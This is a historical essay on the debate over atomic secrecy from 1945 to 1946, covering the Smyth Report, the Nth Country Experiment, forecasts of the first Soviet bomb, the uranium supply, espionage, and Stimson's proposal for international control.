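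Smyth cut mostly engineering. He kept the nuclear physics but took out the work on how to assemble a bomb, including everything on implosion, along with most of the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. Wellerstein counts only two paragraphs in the finished book on Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources. Groves wanted the metallurgy out because an average scientist would find it extremely difficult to do the work without materials he could not obtain. Groves was probably judging what to keep secret by how hard it would be for other countries to rediscover, since publishing results they would struggle to find themselves would give something away. At first sight, though, his test looks more like a reason to publish, because a scientist without the materials could do little with the information. Smyth told Oppenheimer that he was not sure how to apply it.

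The Smyth Report revealed which ways of making fissile material had succeeded and roughly how they worked. Groves thought anyone could soon gather this much from the newspapers. The British government was reluctant to see the report published, and some of those who discussed its release argued that it would help the Soviet Union too much. Truman himself decided to release it, on the advice of Stimson, Bush, Groves and others.

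The Chicago scientists, who opposed secrecy, said that the Smyth Report had revealed "the most essential secret" by describing the route that development had to follow. A trained staff, they said, could take any of the routes it described and discover the rest step by step. Szilard made a similar argument publicly in September 1945. Wellerstein thinks he did so mainly to criticise Groves, who was an easy target because he was threatening scientists with prison for talking after releasing so much himself. But the argument was also a serious one, because if a competent rival could work out the details once it knew the route, the rules that still silenced the scientists protected little.

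The critics seem to have been right about the value of the general picture. Smyth's readers no longer needed to pay for several methods at once, as the Americans had. But the critics' complaint does not fit well with the "no secret" slogan. Scientists who accused the army of giving away an essential secret could not also hold that there had never been one, only that it was gone by the autumn of 1945.

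Soviet specialists studied the book closely. A state railway publisher in Moscow published a translation in 1946 as *Atomnaia energiia dlia voennykh tselei*. Kramish examined it in 1948 and found that the translators had compared different American editions. In the army's first printing, Smyth wrote that an unforeseen effect of fission products very nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from operating. The edition that Princeton University Press published in September 1945 omitted this sentence. The translators said they had worked from the Princeton edition, but they included the missing sentence word for word. Kramish concluded that the Soviet Union had certainly obtained the information, and that it would be unwise to hope that Soviet readers had overlooked anything else. The deletion may have drawn their attention to the sentence.

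This is good evidence that Soviet specialists read the Smyth Report carefully, but it does not show how much time it saved them, especially as Soviet intelligence had other sources. Because the report was published, any engineer could read it without the clearance needed to see stolen papers. In *The Gulag Archipelago*, Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalled having a copy for two nights in a labour camp and later lecturing on it to fellow prisoners in a Moscow cell.

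The censorship also affected how Americans pictured the secret. Because the rules allowed physics but blocked most of the engineering, readers got a story in which physicists had made the bomb almost by themselves. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls the book "brilliantly misleading" for this reason. Wellerstein agrees that it misleads, but gives more weight than others do to the innocent explanation that physicists ran much of the project and naturally thought their own subject was central to it. In August 1944, however, the physics divisions at Los Alamos had about 20 per cent of the laboratory's staff, only slightly more than its administration.

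Kaiser finds that until 1948 those who still believed in atomic secrets mostly thought of them as raw materials, factories and details of manufacture. That September, the House Un-American Activities Committee claimed that a "Scientist X" had passed a complicated formula to a Communist agent during the war. Newspapers and magazines then began to look for the secret in formulas, blueprints and theories. This idea, which Smyth had ridiculed in Life, became more popular, and his own book, which contained much physics and little engineering, may have contributed.

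### What the scientists wanted to keep secret

Few leading scientists thought the United States should publish everything. Oppenheimer told Congress shortly before he left Los Alamos in 1945 that some enforced secrecy was obviously necessary, as Time reported. By then Truman had forbidden the release of new information. Wellerstein relates that Groves was happy with this order while he expected Congress to pass a law soon, but had given up waiting by about the end of October. In November he convened a committee of scientists to work out what to declassify.

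Its seven members included the wartime heads of all the project's major laboratories, with Tolman in the chair. A summary of their advice appears in Oppenheimer (1946), *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which is the official title of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report that he signed with four other advisers. The committee assumed that there would be no international control, and it divided the remaining secrets into three classes:

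- The government should promptly release a large body of scientific fact, together with technical information that had many uses and was not critical.
- It should eventually release some critical items of basic theory, because this would serve American security in the long run. Oppenheimer and his colleagues supposed that the committee was thinking of the harm that secrecy would do to American research.
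- It should keep back the information that bore directly on making weapons and on designing and operating the plants, unless effective international control came into force.

So the men who had directed the work believed that much of it was secret and should stay that way for the time being. Their view contradicts the "no secret" slogan taken literally, but it is compatible with what Smyth wrote in *Life*, since a large body of engineering is not a formula on a slip of paper.

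Oppenheimer and his fellow advisers also tried to estimate what a rival would gain from the theoretical part of the secret, which a person could pass on in speech or writing. A rival who had it could drop unworkable approaches, settle some features of the design earlier, and work on several steps at once instead of waiting for the results of each. They thought this might shorten the work by "a year or so", or might make no significant difference. They could not be more definite because they did not know what the other country already understood or how it planned to proceed. In either case, the rival would still need a major programme that would surely take many years.

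The advisers presented this as a modest risk, and it probably was one compared with the length of a whole weapons programme. But the American monopoly lasted only about four years, and a year is a large part of that. The estimate also left out the know-how that came from American experience. The advisers thought the disclosures needed to begin negotiations would give a rival almost none of it.

### Later evidence on design and know-how

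In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to test how well secrecy protected weapon design. It asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown number of countries that might be next to build a bomb. Its managers made the team communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that the committee members' facial expressions could not give them hints. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute, has collected the surviving records.

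The work took three years instead of the one Livermore had planned. Dobson and Selden submitted their design to a hypothetical test in April 1967, and Livermore judged that they had succeeded. Dobson recalled that James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who worked on the project for the laboratory, told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

The result supports the 1945 scientists' argument in one respect: a very small group rediscovered a workable design without seeing a secret document. But unlike a rival in 1945, the team knew from the start that a bomb would work and could read two decades of open literature on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. Its members were also in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. The experiment is therefore better evidence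 that design secrecy had eroded by the 1960s than that it was worth little at the end of the war. The team also did not build the device or have to make the material for it.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) argue that know-how, which they call tacit knowledge, is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They draw on the history of the weapons and the recollections of their designers. They conclude that if designing stopped and no new generation learned the skills, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in an important but qualified sense. A country that wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the work rather than merely copy it.

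Los Alamos is one of their examples. In an article for The Independent, they recount that the project's physicists first expected producing fissile material to be the hard part and the bomb itself to be comparatively simple. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory because its task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated. The same mistake could have affected the scientists' forecasts about other countries, because people who underestimate engineering will tend to think that a rival with good physicists is closer to a bomb than it is.

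These findings are more compatible than they may seem. Dobson and Selden worked a design out again using skills acquired in years of training and research, rather than copying a weapon from documents, and MacKenzie and Spinardi expect newcomers to have to do something similar. Frank held a similar view. He told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought it much harder to transfer understanding. Because the experiment ended with a design on paper, it cannot show how far a good design is from a working weapon.

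Kaiser argues for the importance of know-how by noting that every later country to build an atomic bomb took longer than the United States, although all of them started with more information. This counts against the idea that latecomers can simply follow instructions, but it does not establish that missing know-how slowed them, because few governments have ever put as much money and urgency into a project as the American government did during the war. Kaiser's example of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan is more direct evidence. Khan supplied other countries with equipment and trained people, which Kaiser considers the most dangerous combination for the spread of nuclear weapons. Even the Russian intelligence service, which had an interest in its own reputation, did not claim that documents were enough. The Moscow Times reported in *Ex KGB* that the service's deputy head acknowledged using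 foreign information but said an atomic bomb was not something anyone could look at and copy.

Know-how makes the "no secret" slogan harder to judge. If the most valuable knowledge exists only in people's skills, a government gains less than it might expect from keeping papers secret, and the scientists were right to say so. But those skills spread slowly, so a country that has them may stay ahead for years without much censorship because its rivals need time to train their own people.

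### "No secret" and "no monopoly"

In this debate, the claim that a government could not keep the relevant knowledge from others ("no secret") was easy to confuse with the claim that others would build the weapon ("no monopoly"). International control was urgent only if the second claim was true, because a country that understood the bomb but could not make one could not threaten anyone with it.

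The scientists' main argument was that other countries could rediscover the science independently. This would hold even if the Americans kept every document locked away, so it does not depend on the "no secret" slogan. A country could also have the knowledge without having a bomb. According to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, Britain and Canada shared the Americans' theoretical knowledge, some of their know-how and their access to raw materials, but not their plants or weapons. Canada never built a bomb of its own, which suggests that a government must also want one enough to pay for it.

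In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis gives a partial list of what a country needs, besides the will, to build a nuclear weapon. The list includes specialists, plants, fissile material, money, institutions that can manage a very large construction project, and somewhere to build and test the device. Publishing or hiding all of physics would not have changed which countries had these things or uranium ore.

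To argue from "no secret" to "no monopoly", the scientists had to show that at least one other country had the ore, the industry and the will to build a bomb, as well as the physicists. They assumed the will, which was plausible for the Soviet Union. The Franck committee had argued the point about ore but said little about industry. A sceptic could accept everything Smyth wrote in Life and still expect the Soviet Union to need twenty years.

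## How long the American monopoly was expected to last, and how long it did

General Groves was the most prominent sceptic of this kind. He thought Soviet scientists might master the physics in about three years, but he expected industrial limitations to delay them much longer, and by the end of 1945 his preferred forecast was twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years and one month after Trinity.

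### The forecasts of 1944 to 1949

Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* compares the forecasts that generals, scientists and politicians made at the time, while Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) traces the CIA's forecasts from 1946 to the week of the Soviet test.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Implied year | Against the test of August 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | About four years or less | 1948 or earlier | About a year or more too early |
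| Franck committee | June 1945 | Three or four years to overcome the American head start | 1948–49 | Right to within about a year |
| Franck committee | June 1945 | Eight to ten years to draw level | 1953–55 | Concerns parity, not a first bomb |
| Groves | September 1945 | About ten years | 1955 | Six years too late |
| Groves | October 1945 | Five to 20 years | 1950–65 | One to 16 years too late |
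| Szilard | October 1945 | Six years | 1951 | Two years too late |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, more likely 20 | 1960–65 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps two years | 1947 | Nearly two years too early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years | 1951 | About two years too late |
| CIA | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 1950–53 | Up to four years too late |
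| CIA | December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 | 1953 or later | About four years too late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | By January 1951 | 1951 | 16 months too late |
| CIA | July 1948, repeated on 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 1953 | Nearly four years too late |

The forecasts differed in their starting points and in the event they predicted. The Franck Report counted both its figures from the first demonstration of the bomb, and never said whether "overcoming the head start" meant testing a weapon or only reaching the point from which the Americans could build one. Bush and Conant counted from a time when the United States had no bomb. Gordin calls this the problem of specification. A person who said "five years" might mean five years to a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile,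 and some people who said it in 1945 were still saying it in 1949, when it meant 1954. The agreement on five years was reassuring, but the forecasters had different and sometimes conflicting reasons for the figure.

Gordin also finds that people with more access to secret information tended to expect a longer monopoly. Compton, who had run the Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that the Soviet Union would need until at least 1952 to build a bomb and that he would not be surprised if it had none before 1970. Oppenheimer wrote the same year that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", which he later admitted was a bad guess. But access cannot be the whole explanation, since Bush and the Franck committee also worked inside the project and gave some of the shortest forecasts. People's professions probably mattered too. Physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before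 the war and respected them, while Groves, an engineer, thought the physics was the easy part.

The new Air Force, which would deliver the bombs, preferred forecasts of a short monopoly, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, preferred forecasts of a long one. According to a summary of Gordin's book in Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), the Air Force correctly predicted when the Soviets would have a bomb, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected one in the mid- to late 1950s. Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build one, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*.

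### Groves and the uranium of the world

Groves argued publicly that industrial problems would delay a Soviet bomb. In September 1945 he told a meeting at the War Department that solving them would take the Soviet Union five years with a major effort, in addition to the three years for the science. He raised his estimate in the following weeks. In June 1948 he wrote in the Saturday Evening Post that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb within a decade even if the Americans had sent it the complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. By his figures, which War on the Rocks repeats, one plant at Oak Ridge had needed 12,000 construction drawings, and the blueprints for the whole site would have weighed more than 230 tons.

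He had a point about know-how, though it was an odd one to hear from the man who had guarded those blueprints.

Groves had another reason for confidence, which he could not mention in public. He chaired the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body that bought uranium and thorium to supply the Manhattan Project and to keep the ore out of other hands. On 3 December 1945, he reported to Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of the uranium output of the countries then producing it, and about 65 per cent of the world's thorium (*The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, 1945). Soviet ore was "far inferior", he wrote, and probably could not be made available "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". Eight days later he told a public meeting in Washington that the bomb was a problem for "our grandchildren",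 according to a paper of the period in the collection of ICAAD, an advocacy group.

The 97 per cent was a share of current output, not of what lay in the ground, and hardly anyone had looked for uranium because its main use had been as a yellow pigment. In his letter, Groves estimated that Russia and Argentina held 65 per cent of the large low-grade deposits that might be developed in ten years or more if cost were ignored. He also warned that all his figures were rough and that complete control of the world's supply was impossible. He therefore had most of what he needed to doubt a twenty-year monopoly, but he treated the cost of poor ore as a barrier, even though a government that wanted the bomb badly enough could pay it.

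Groves told Patterson that the findings deserved the highest order of secrecy, even from American citizens, who might be tempted to profit from them. As Gordin points out, most of the people arguing about the monopoly in public therefore did not know the Trust existed. They could dispute Groves's opinion of Soviet engineers, but no independent geologist could object that 97 per cent of a barely explored market was a weak basis for a forecast. The scientists had to argue about ore in general terms, as the Franck committee had done, but their argument proved more accurate than Groves's figures.

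The Soviet government knew more about the uranium buying programme than the American public did. In February 1945 one of its agents, probably the British diplomat Donald Maclean, reported that the United States and Britain were cornering the uranium market (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). The secrecy therefore protected Groves's estimate from American criticism but did not hide the programme from its target, the Soviet Union.

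### Calcium from Bitterfeld

The CIA's analysts were wrong because they put too much trust in the same assumption about ore, and Steury shows how they used it to dismiss better evidence. Secrecy does not explain their error, since they had access to classified material and many of them had worked in the Manhattan Project's own intelligence section.

In December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant had begun making 500 kilograms of distilled metallic calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. By mid-January output had reached 30 tons a month, while the entire United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and no civilian industry could have used so much of it. The engineer later supplied shipping papers for three rail cars bound for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow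 where the CIA already knew that German specialists were processing uranium. Wartime aerial photographs of the plant supported his production figures.

Calculations from the calcium suggested that the Soviet Union might be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In a report of 1 June 1947, the analysts acknowledged that this looked like preparation for two large plutonium-producing reactors. But they believed Soviet uranium reserves could not support a project of that size, so they concluded that the project was going badly and that the Soviet Union had at most a very small pilot reactor, like Fermi's in Chicago. If it then matched the American pace, it could have a bomb in January 1950 at the earliest.

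They should have revised the estimate of reserves instead. That estimate came from prewar geological surveys, which looked like hard data to people trained as physicists and engineers, while the calcium report came from a spy. In a July 1948 memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Atomic Archive), the agency concluded that Soviet reserves were larger than it had thought. It raised its estimate of how many bombs the Soviet Union could make but didn't change the expected date of the first one. A mid-1949 status report in the National Security Archive refers to evidence that the Soviet Union had finished what looked like a plutonium extraction plant, but still gives mid-1950 as the earliest feasible date for a bomb.

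The analysts also gave no weight to espionage. As late as July 1950, after Fuchs had confessed, the CIA held that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from its agents in the Manhattan Project. Groves, who knew more than anyone about the spying on his project, seems to have left it out of his forecasts too. Nearly all the American estimates were therefore of how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb on its own.

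### From Leningrad to the test site

Soviet physicists were working on the physics of an atomic bomb before any spy reported on it. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, describes work by Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton in Leningrad between 1939 and 1941. They studied the conditions for a chain reaction and calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of fissile material. They started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published in an ordinary journal. Peierls and his colleague Otto Frisch used the same paper as the basis for the secret memorandum that set off the British bomb project. The German invasion of June 1941 interrupted the Soviet work before Zeldovich and Khariton could publish their result.

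This is the best single piece of evidence for the scientists' claim about independent rediscovery. Ord adds that only the British and Soviet programmes are certain to have worked out for themselves that a uranium bomb must use fast neutrons. The Americans overlooked this for two years, until the British told them.

A British government report on the feasibility of a bomb, known as the MAUD report, reached Moscow in the autumn of 1941, probably through John Cairncross, a minister's private secretary. Nothing came of it for a year, because the German army was approaching Moscow and Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Meanwhile a young physicist, Georgii Flerov, noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics. From this alone he guessed that the United States was secretly working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet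 project, as The New York Review of Books recounts.

Stalin signed a directive on 28 September 1942 to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible, and Igor Kurchatov took charge of the work. The project stayed small during the war. According to Ord, it had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943, and in May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only 400 more people. Stalin expanded it in response to Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945 he set up a Special Committee on the Atomic Bomb under Beria, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. In January 1946, though the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war, he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense.

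At that point the Soviet government did not know where its uranium would come from. It had a few undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and access to the old Jáchymov mine in Czechoslovakia, which could not produce much. During the war, Kurchatov had even tried to order uranium through Lend-Lease, the American programme of supplies to the Allies. Ethan Pollock tells the story in Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues (2011), *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*. Kurchatov asked for eight tons of uranium oxide and eight tons of uranium salts. Groves worried that a refusal would reveal the American project, so he sent half a ton of salts and two pounds of metal, which helped Kurchatov with his experiments.

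The first large supply came from Germany. In 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went there with a search party and found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Khariton later said Kurchatov believed this had saved them a year in building their first reactor. American troops had already removed about 1,000 tons from territory due to come under Soviet occupation. In 1946 prospectors found very large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in the Soviet zone of Germany. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that most of the uranium for the early project came from Eastern Europe, although the Taboshar mine in Tajikistan and deposits in the Urals contributed.

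The Franck committee had expected the Soviet Union to find ore at home, and mentioned only in a parenthesis that its sphere of influence took in further territory. Ore from that territory mattered more for the first Soviet bomb than ore from home.

The ore was poor, with a uranium content that Steury puts as low as one or two per cent, against 50 per cent or more for what the Americans called high-grade ore. The Soviet government used mass labour to make up for this. According to official figures for 1951, more than 600,000 people worked on the project, over four times the Manhattan Project's peak, and about half of them were mining or looking for uranium. Stalin disregarded the costs of production, which Groves had thought very unlikely.

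Kurchatov's first reactor started up in December 1946, 16 months after Hiroshima. The first production reactor, in the Urals, followed in mid-1948, and the test in Kazakhstan came about 14 months later. The bomb used plutonium and implosion, like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

The Soviet Union took 32 months to get from its first reactor to its first explosion, and the United States took 31. The CIA analysts of June 1947 were right to expect the American pace, but they counted from a date about half a year too late. The same calculation from December 1946 gives July 1949, a few weeks before the Soviet test.

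### What the spies supplied

Ord lists what Soviet intelligence obtained. In March 1943 it learned, probably from Fuchs, that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium, which could be used in a bomb. In October 1944 Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, described the implosion bomb and the purification of plutonium. David Greenglass, an army machinist there, supplied information about the implosion charges and the part that starts the chain reaction. Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos from August 1944 to August 1946, gave by far the fullest account of the design. Other spies included Oscar Seborer, whom historians identified only recently, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). By one Soviet estimate, the material totaled 10,000 typed pages.

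Kurchatov wrote to a senior official that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research" (quoted in Carnegie Corporation, 1995). According to The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, accounts published in Russia until the 1990s credited only the talent of Soviet physicists and the state's ability to organise, while Western writers regarded the first Soviet reactor and bomb as near copies of American ones.

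Estimates of the time saved vary, partly because nobody can observe the history without the spies.

- Ord reports that the usual estimate is one to two years.
- Richard Rhodes, the author of two long histories of nuclear weapons, puts it at two years. His main reason is that Soviet scientists learned about plutonium in March 1943, when they would otherwise have had to wait for the Smyth Report in August 1945.
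- Holloway believes the secrets saved "months or even years", in the Carnegie Corporation's summary, and said in his interview that without them the Soviet physicists could have gone ahead, but more slowly.
- Gordin gives no figure. He argues that the shortage of uranium, the ruined heavy industry and the needs of the civilian economy slowed the Soviet project most.

Rhodes's reason seems to set a rough upper limit on that part of the time saved. For most of the twenty-nine months between March 1943 and August 1945, Kurchatov had a few dozen people and almost no uranium. His team could think about plutonium and plan for it, but could not make any. A project that small does not finish a month sooner for every month it knows the right answer early.

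A bomb needs both a design and a core, and the Soviets worked on the two at the same time. The stolen design therefore brought their first test forward only if the designers would otherwise have finished after the plutonium was ready. That might well have been the case, because implosion had taken the Americans about a year. Without the information from Fuchs and Hall, Soviet designers might have found out late that a gun design would not work for plutonium, and the plutonium might have gone unused while they solved the problem. But the Soviets had good physicists and several years in which to find this out.

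The Soviet leaders' distrust of their own agents also reduced what they gained from the intelligence. Only Beria and Kurchatov saw all of it, and because it might have been planted, they set separate teams to check it. Much of the Soviet work therefore repeated American work. The intelligence mostly helped Kurchatov choose which lines of research to follow and made him more confident that they would succeed.

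Evidence suggests that the supply of material, more than design, set the pace of the Soviet project. Half of the workforce was mining or prospecting. By Kurchatov's account, a single cache of uranium oxide saved a year on the first reactor. Even with the stolen papers, the Soviet Union took as long as the United States to get from a first reactor to a bomb. That comparison may understate the papers' value, because the war had wrecked Soviet industry and the interval might have been longer without them.

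Britain's experience also suggests that knowledge alone was not enough to build a bomb quickly. Britain had much of the American knowledge without stealing it, but tested its first bomb only in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. It lacked the production plants, and its government gave its project far lower priority than Stalin gave his.

### The monopoly with and without theft

Comparing two times helps separate rediscovery from theft. T1 is the time from Trinity to a first Soviet bomb without stolen information, and T2 is the time with it. T2 is known to be about 4.1 years. T1 minus T2 is the extra time that perfect secrecy could have given the United States. Under T1, the Soviet Union still has everything it got by other means, namely the news of Hiroshima, the Smyth Report, German specialists and captured ore.

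The usual estimate of T1 minus T2 is one to two years, which makes T1 five to six years and would put the first Soviet bomb between the summers of 1950 and 1951. If plutonium alone determined the date, the difference could be only a few months. Rhodes's two years is the longest definite figure among these historians, but a longer delay is conceivable. Intelligence reports helped persuade Stalin to start a project during the war, and without them Kurchatov might have had no laboratory to expand in August 1945. A reasonable range for T1 minus T2 is therefore a few months to two years, with the upper half more likely than the lower.

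Gordin would probably object to this exercise. In his reply to Schweber and colleagues, he declines to argue about how things might have turned out differently and stresses how little the surviving papers reveal about Stalin's own decisions. This is a fair warning against precision. But anyone who claims that spies ended the monopoly, or that they made no difference, is already guessing T1, and it is better to do so openly.

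Since the forecasters mostly ignored espionage, T1 is a fairer measure of their judgement than the date of the actual Soviet test. Szilard's six years and Bethe and Seitz's 1951 looked two years too long against the actual test, but they are about right against T1. The Franck committee's three or four years, which seemed the best forecast in the table, now looks somewhat too short, as does Bush and Conant's forecast. Both came close to the real date partly because of spying they had not allowed for. The British committee's January 1951 also falls inside the T1 range, although it rested on the mistaken belief about uranium.

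The evidence suggests that even if no secrets had leaked, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb within about six years, not the twenty that Groves had predicted. He did not blame treachery in his forecasts, and he could not consistently have blamed it afterwards, because he had told the public that complete blueprints would not be enough.

The scientists were right that the monopoly would be short even without theft, and right about the quality of Soviet physics. But their reasoning was incomplete, because they had hardly discussed industry, where Gordin thinks the real obstacles lay. He thinks their estimate turned out close because Stalin could force almost everything except the physics to go faster. A less ruthless government with equally good physicists might have taken much longer, as the British did.

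If Kurchatov was right about the uranium oxide from Neustadt, it saved him about as much time as all the espionage combined, by the lower of the usual estimates. American search parties had removed ten times as much uranium from the same region but missed this store.

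## The public debate of 1945–46 and the Atomic Energy Act

Henry Stimson thought the length of the monopoly mattered less than Groves or the scientists supposed. On 11 September 1945, ten days before he retired as Secretary of War, he proposed to Truman that the United States approach Moscow directly about the bomb. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) estimated that the Soviet Union would need four to twenty years to learn the secrets of production, but wrote that it was far more important that the Soviet Union be a willing partner by the time it succeeded.

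### Stimson's proposal and the Cabinet

Stimson expected an Anglo-American monopoly to drive the Soviet Union into a secret arms race. He admitted that offering partnership meant gambling on Soviet good faith and might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner. But he thought it riskier to keep negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", since that would increase Soviet distrust and make a lasting agreement less likely. At Potsdam he had doubted that the United States could safely share the bomb with a police state, but he now thought that demanding political reform first would cause so much resentment that it would defeat its own purpose.

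Stimson suggested that the United States offer to stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It could also impound its existing bombs if all three promised never to use one unless they all agreed. He insisted that the offer come from the United States, with British backing, because he thought the Soviets would not take a proposal from a large group of nations seriously. France, China and the United Nations could join later.

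This case for control would hold even if Groves was right about the twenty years. Its weakness was that Stimson did not mention inspection in the memorandum. He relied instead on a lesson from his own life, that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". The Franck committee had insisted on inspectors. Under Stimson's terms, a Soviet government that promised to stop work could have continued in secret, and Stalin had put Beria in charge of a bomb project three weeks before the memorandum.

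The Cabinet discussed the bomb on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. According to the Truman Library's notes, *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), he said that the country had no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away". Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. Fred Vinson, the Treasury Secretary, replied that if the United States gave this away, it should, to be consistent, give away all its other military devices, and that it might get nothing in return. Truman pointed out that they were considering an exchange of scientific knowledge, not industrial knowledge. Abe Fortas, of the Interior Department, thought the secret would not last long once industry was using atomic energy.

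The notes record seven people agreeing with Stimson, although one of them wanted to wait six months before deciding. Three, including Vinson, wanted to keep the secret. A history of these months by OSTI, the Energy Department's information office, nevertheless describes the Cabinet as unenthusiastic. The two accounts may be compatible, because the Cabinet mostly discussed whether to share information. The notes do not mention halting production or impounding bombs, so support for exchanging science was not necessarily support for Stimson's plan.

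Truman asked attendees for their views in writing. Patterson, in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, backed Stimson and noted that Stimson had not proposed revealing how to produce the weapons. Acheson argued that secrecy was futile and dangerous, according to an archive's description of his memorandum, *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). Papers Past's *Atomic Bomb Secret*, a newspaper report from a few days after the meeting, reported only a belief that Truman thought he could rightly withhold the bomb because Stalin had refused to share Soviet weapons secrets during the war. The Cabinet notes instead record Truman saying that a lasting peace required mutual trust.

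### Truman on the secret

Truman first promised secrecy on the day Hiroshima was bombed, when he announced that the government did not intend to divulge the technical processes of production, as the law-review article *Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy* recounts. In a radio report three days later, reprinted on the history website Bunk, he said that the United States, Britain and Canada would not reveal the secret until they had found a way to control the bomb.

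Truman's message to Congress on 3 October sounded quite different (Truman Library, 1945). He reported that scientists were almost unanimous that the essential theory was "already widely known" and largely agreed that foreign research could catch up with American theory in time. He warned of a desperate arms race and proposed talks on international control. Some of the language closely resembles Stimson's, including a remark that the world could no longer rely on "the slow progress of time". But Truman dropped Stimson's main recommendation. He would talk to Britain and Canada first and then to "other nations", and he did not name the Soviet Union. He also ruled out discussing how to manufacture the bomb.

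Time concluded from the message that there was "no lasting secret". Truman had said only that the theory would not stay American. At a press conference five days later, he said that scientists in every country knew the science but that the know-how was "our secret", which the United States would not share even with its allies (transcript, Truman Library, 1945). He doubted that sharing it would help them, because they lacked the industrial plant and engineering ability. If other countries caught up, he said, they would have to do it "on their own hook, just as we did". When a reporter asked whether the Soviet Union might eventually be able to use the know-how, Truman replied that the reporter's guess was as good as his.

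Truman had thus accepted that independent rediscovery was possible without committing himself on when, or even whether, it would happen. In his Navy Day speech on 27 October, he called American possession of the bomb "a sacred trust", as Time's *The Presidency Power Peace* reports. Less than three weeks later, he signed the declaration that no nation could have a monopoly. After the Soviet test in 1949, he quoted his October message and recalled the declaration to show that his government had always taken the possibility of rediscovery into account (Truman Library, 1949). The declaration supports him better than the message, which was about theory.

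### The scientists organise

Soon after the bombings, scientists at the project's laboratories formed associations, including the Atomic Scientists of Chicago and similar groups at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Drueding (2004) finds that the groups shared the beliefs that other countries could reproduce the discoveries independently and would soon have the bomb, and that only international control could prevent an arms race. Drueding's thesis, *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, draws heavily on Alice Kimball Smith's history of the movement. For two months the groups said little in public because the War Department had asked them to be discreet.

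The scientists began to speak out publicly over a bill on domestic atomic energy that reached Congress on the same day as Truman's message. By the end of October, scientists from every major project laboratory had gathered in Washington to form the national Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. Most of its early representatives were young, and only six of the 23 delegates at its Washington office in November were 35 or older. The Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* dates the group's founding to November and puts its membership at nearly 2,500 by 1948.

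The movement reached the public through lectures, broadcasts, magazine articles and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which the Chicago group started in December 1945. Einstein chaired a separate fundraising committee. Drueding calls the book *One World or None* (1946) the movement's greatest educational effort. Its chapters covered the danger and possible responses, and one contained Bethe and Seitz's five-year forecast. Arthur Compton argued in the introduction that the world had to choose between reorganising society so that wars could not recur and keeping to an outworn tradition of self-defence that would lead to catastrophe.

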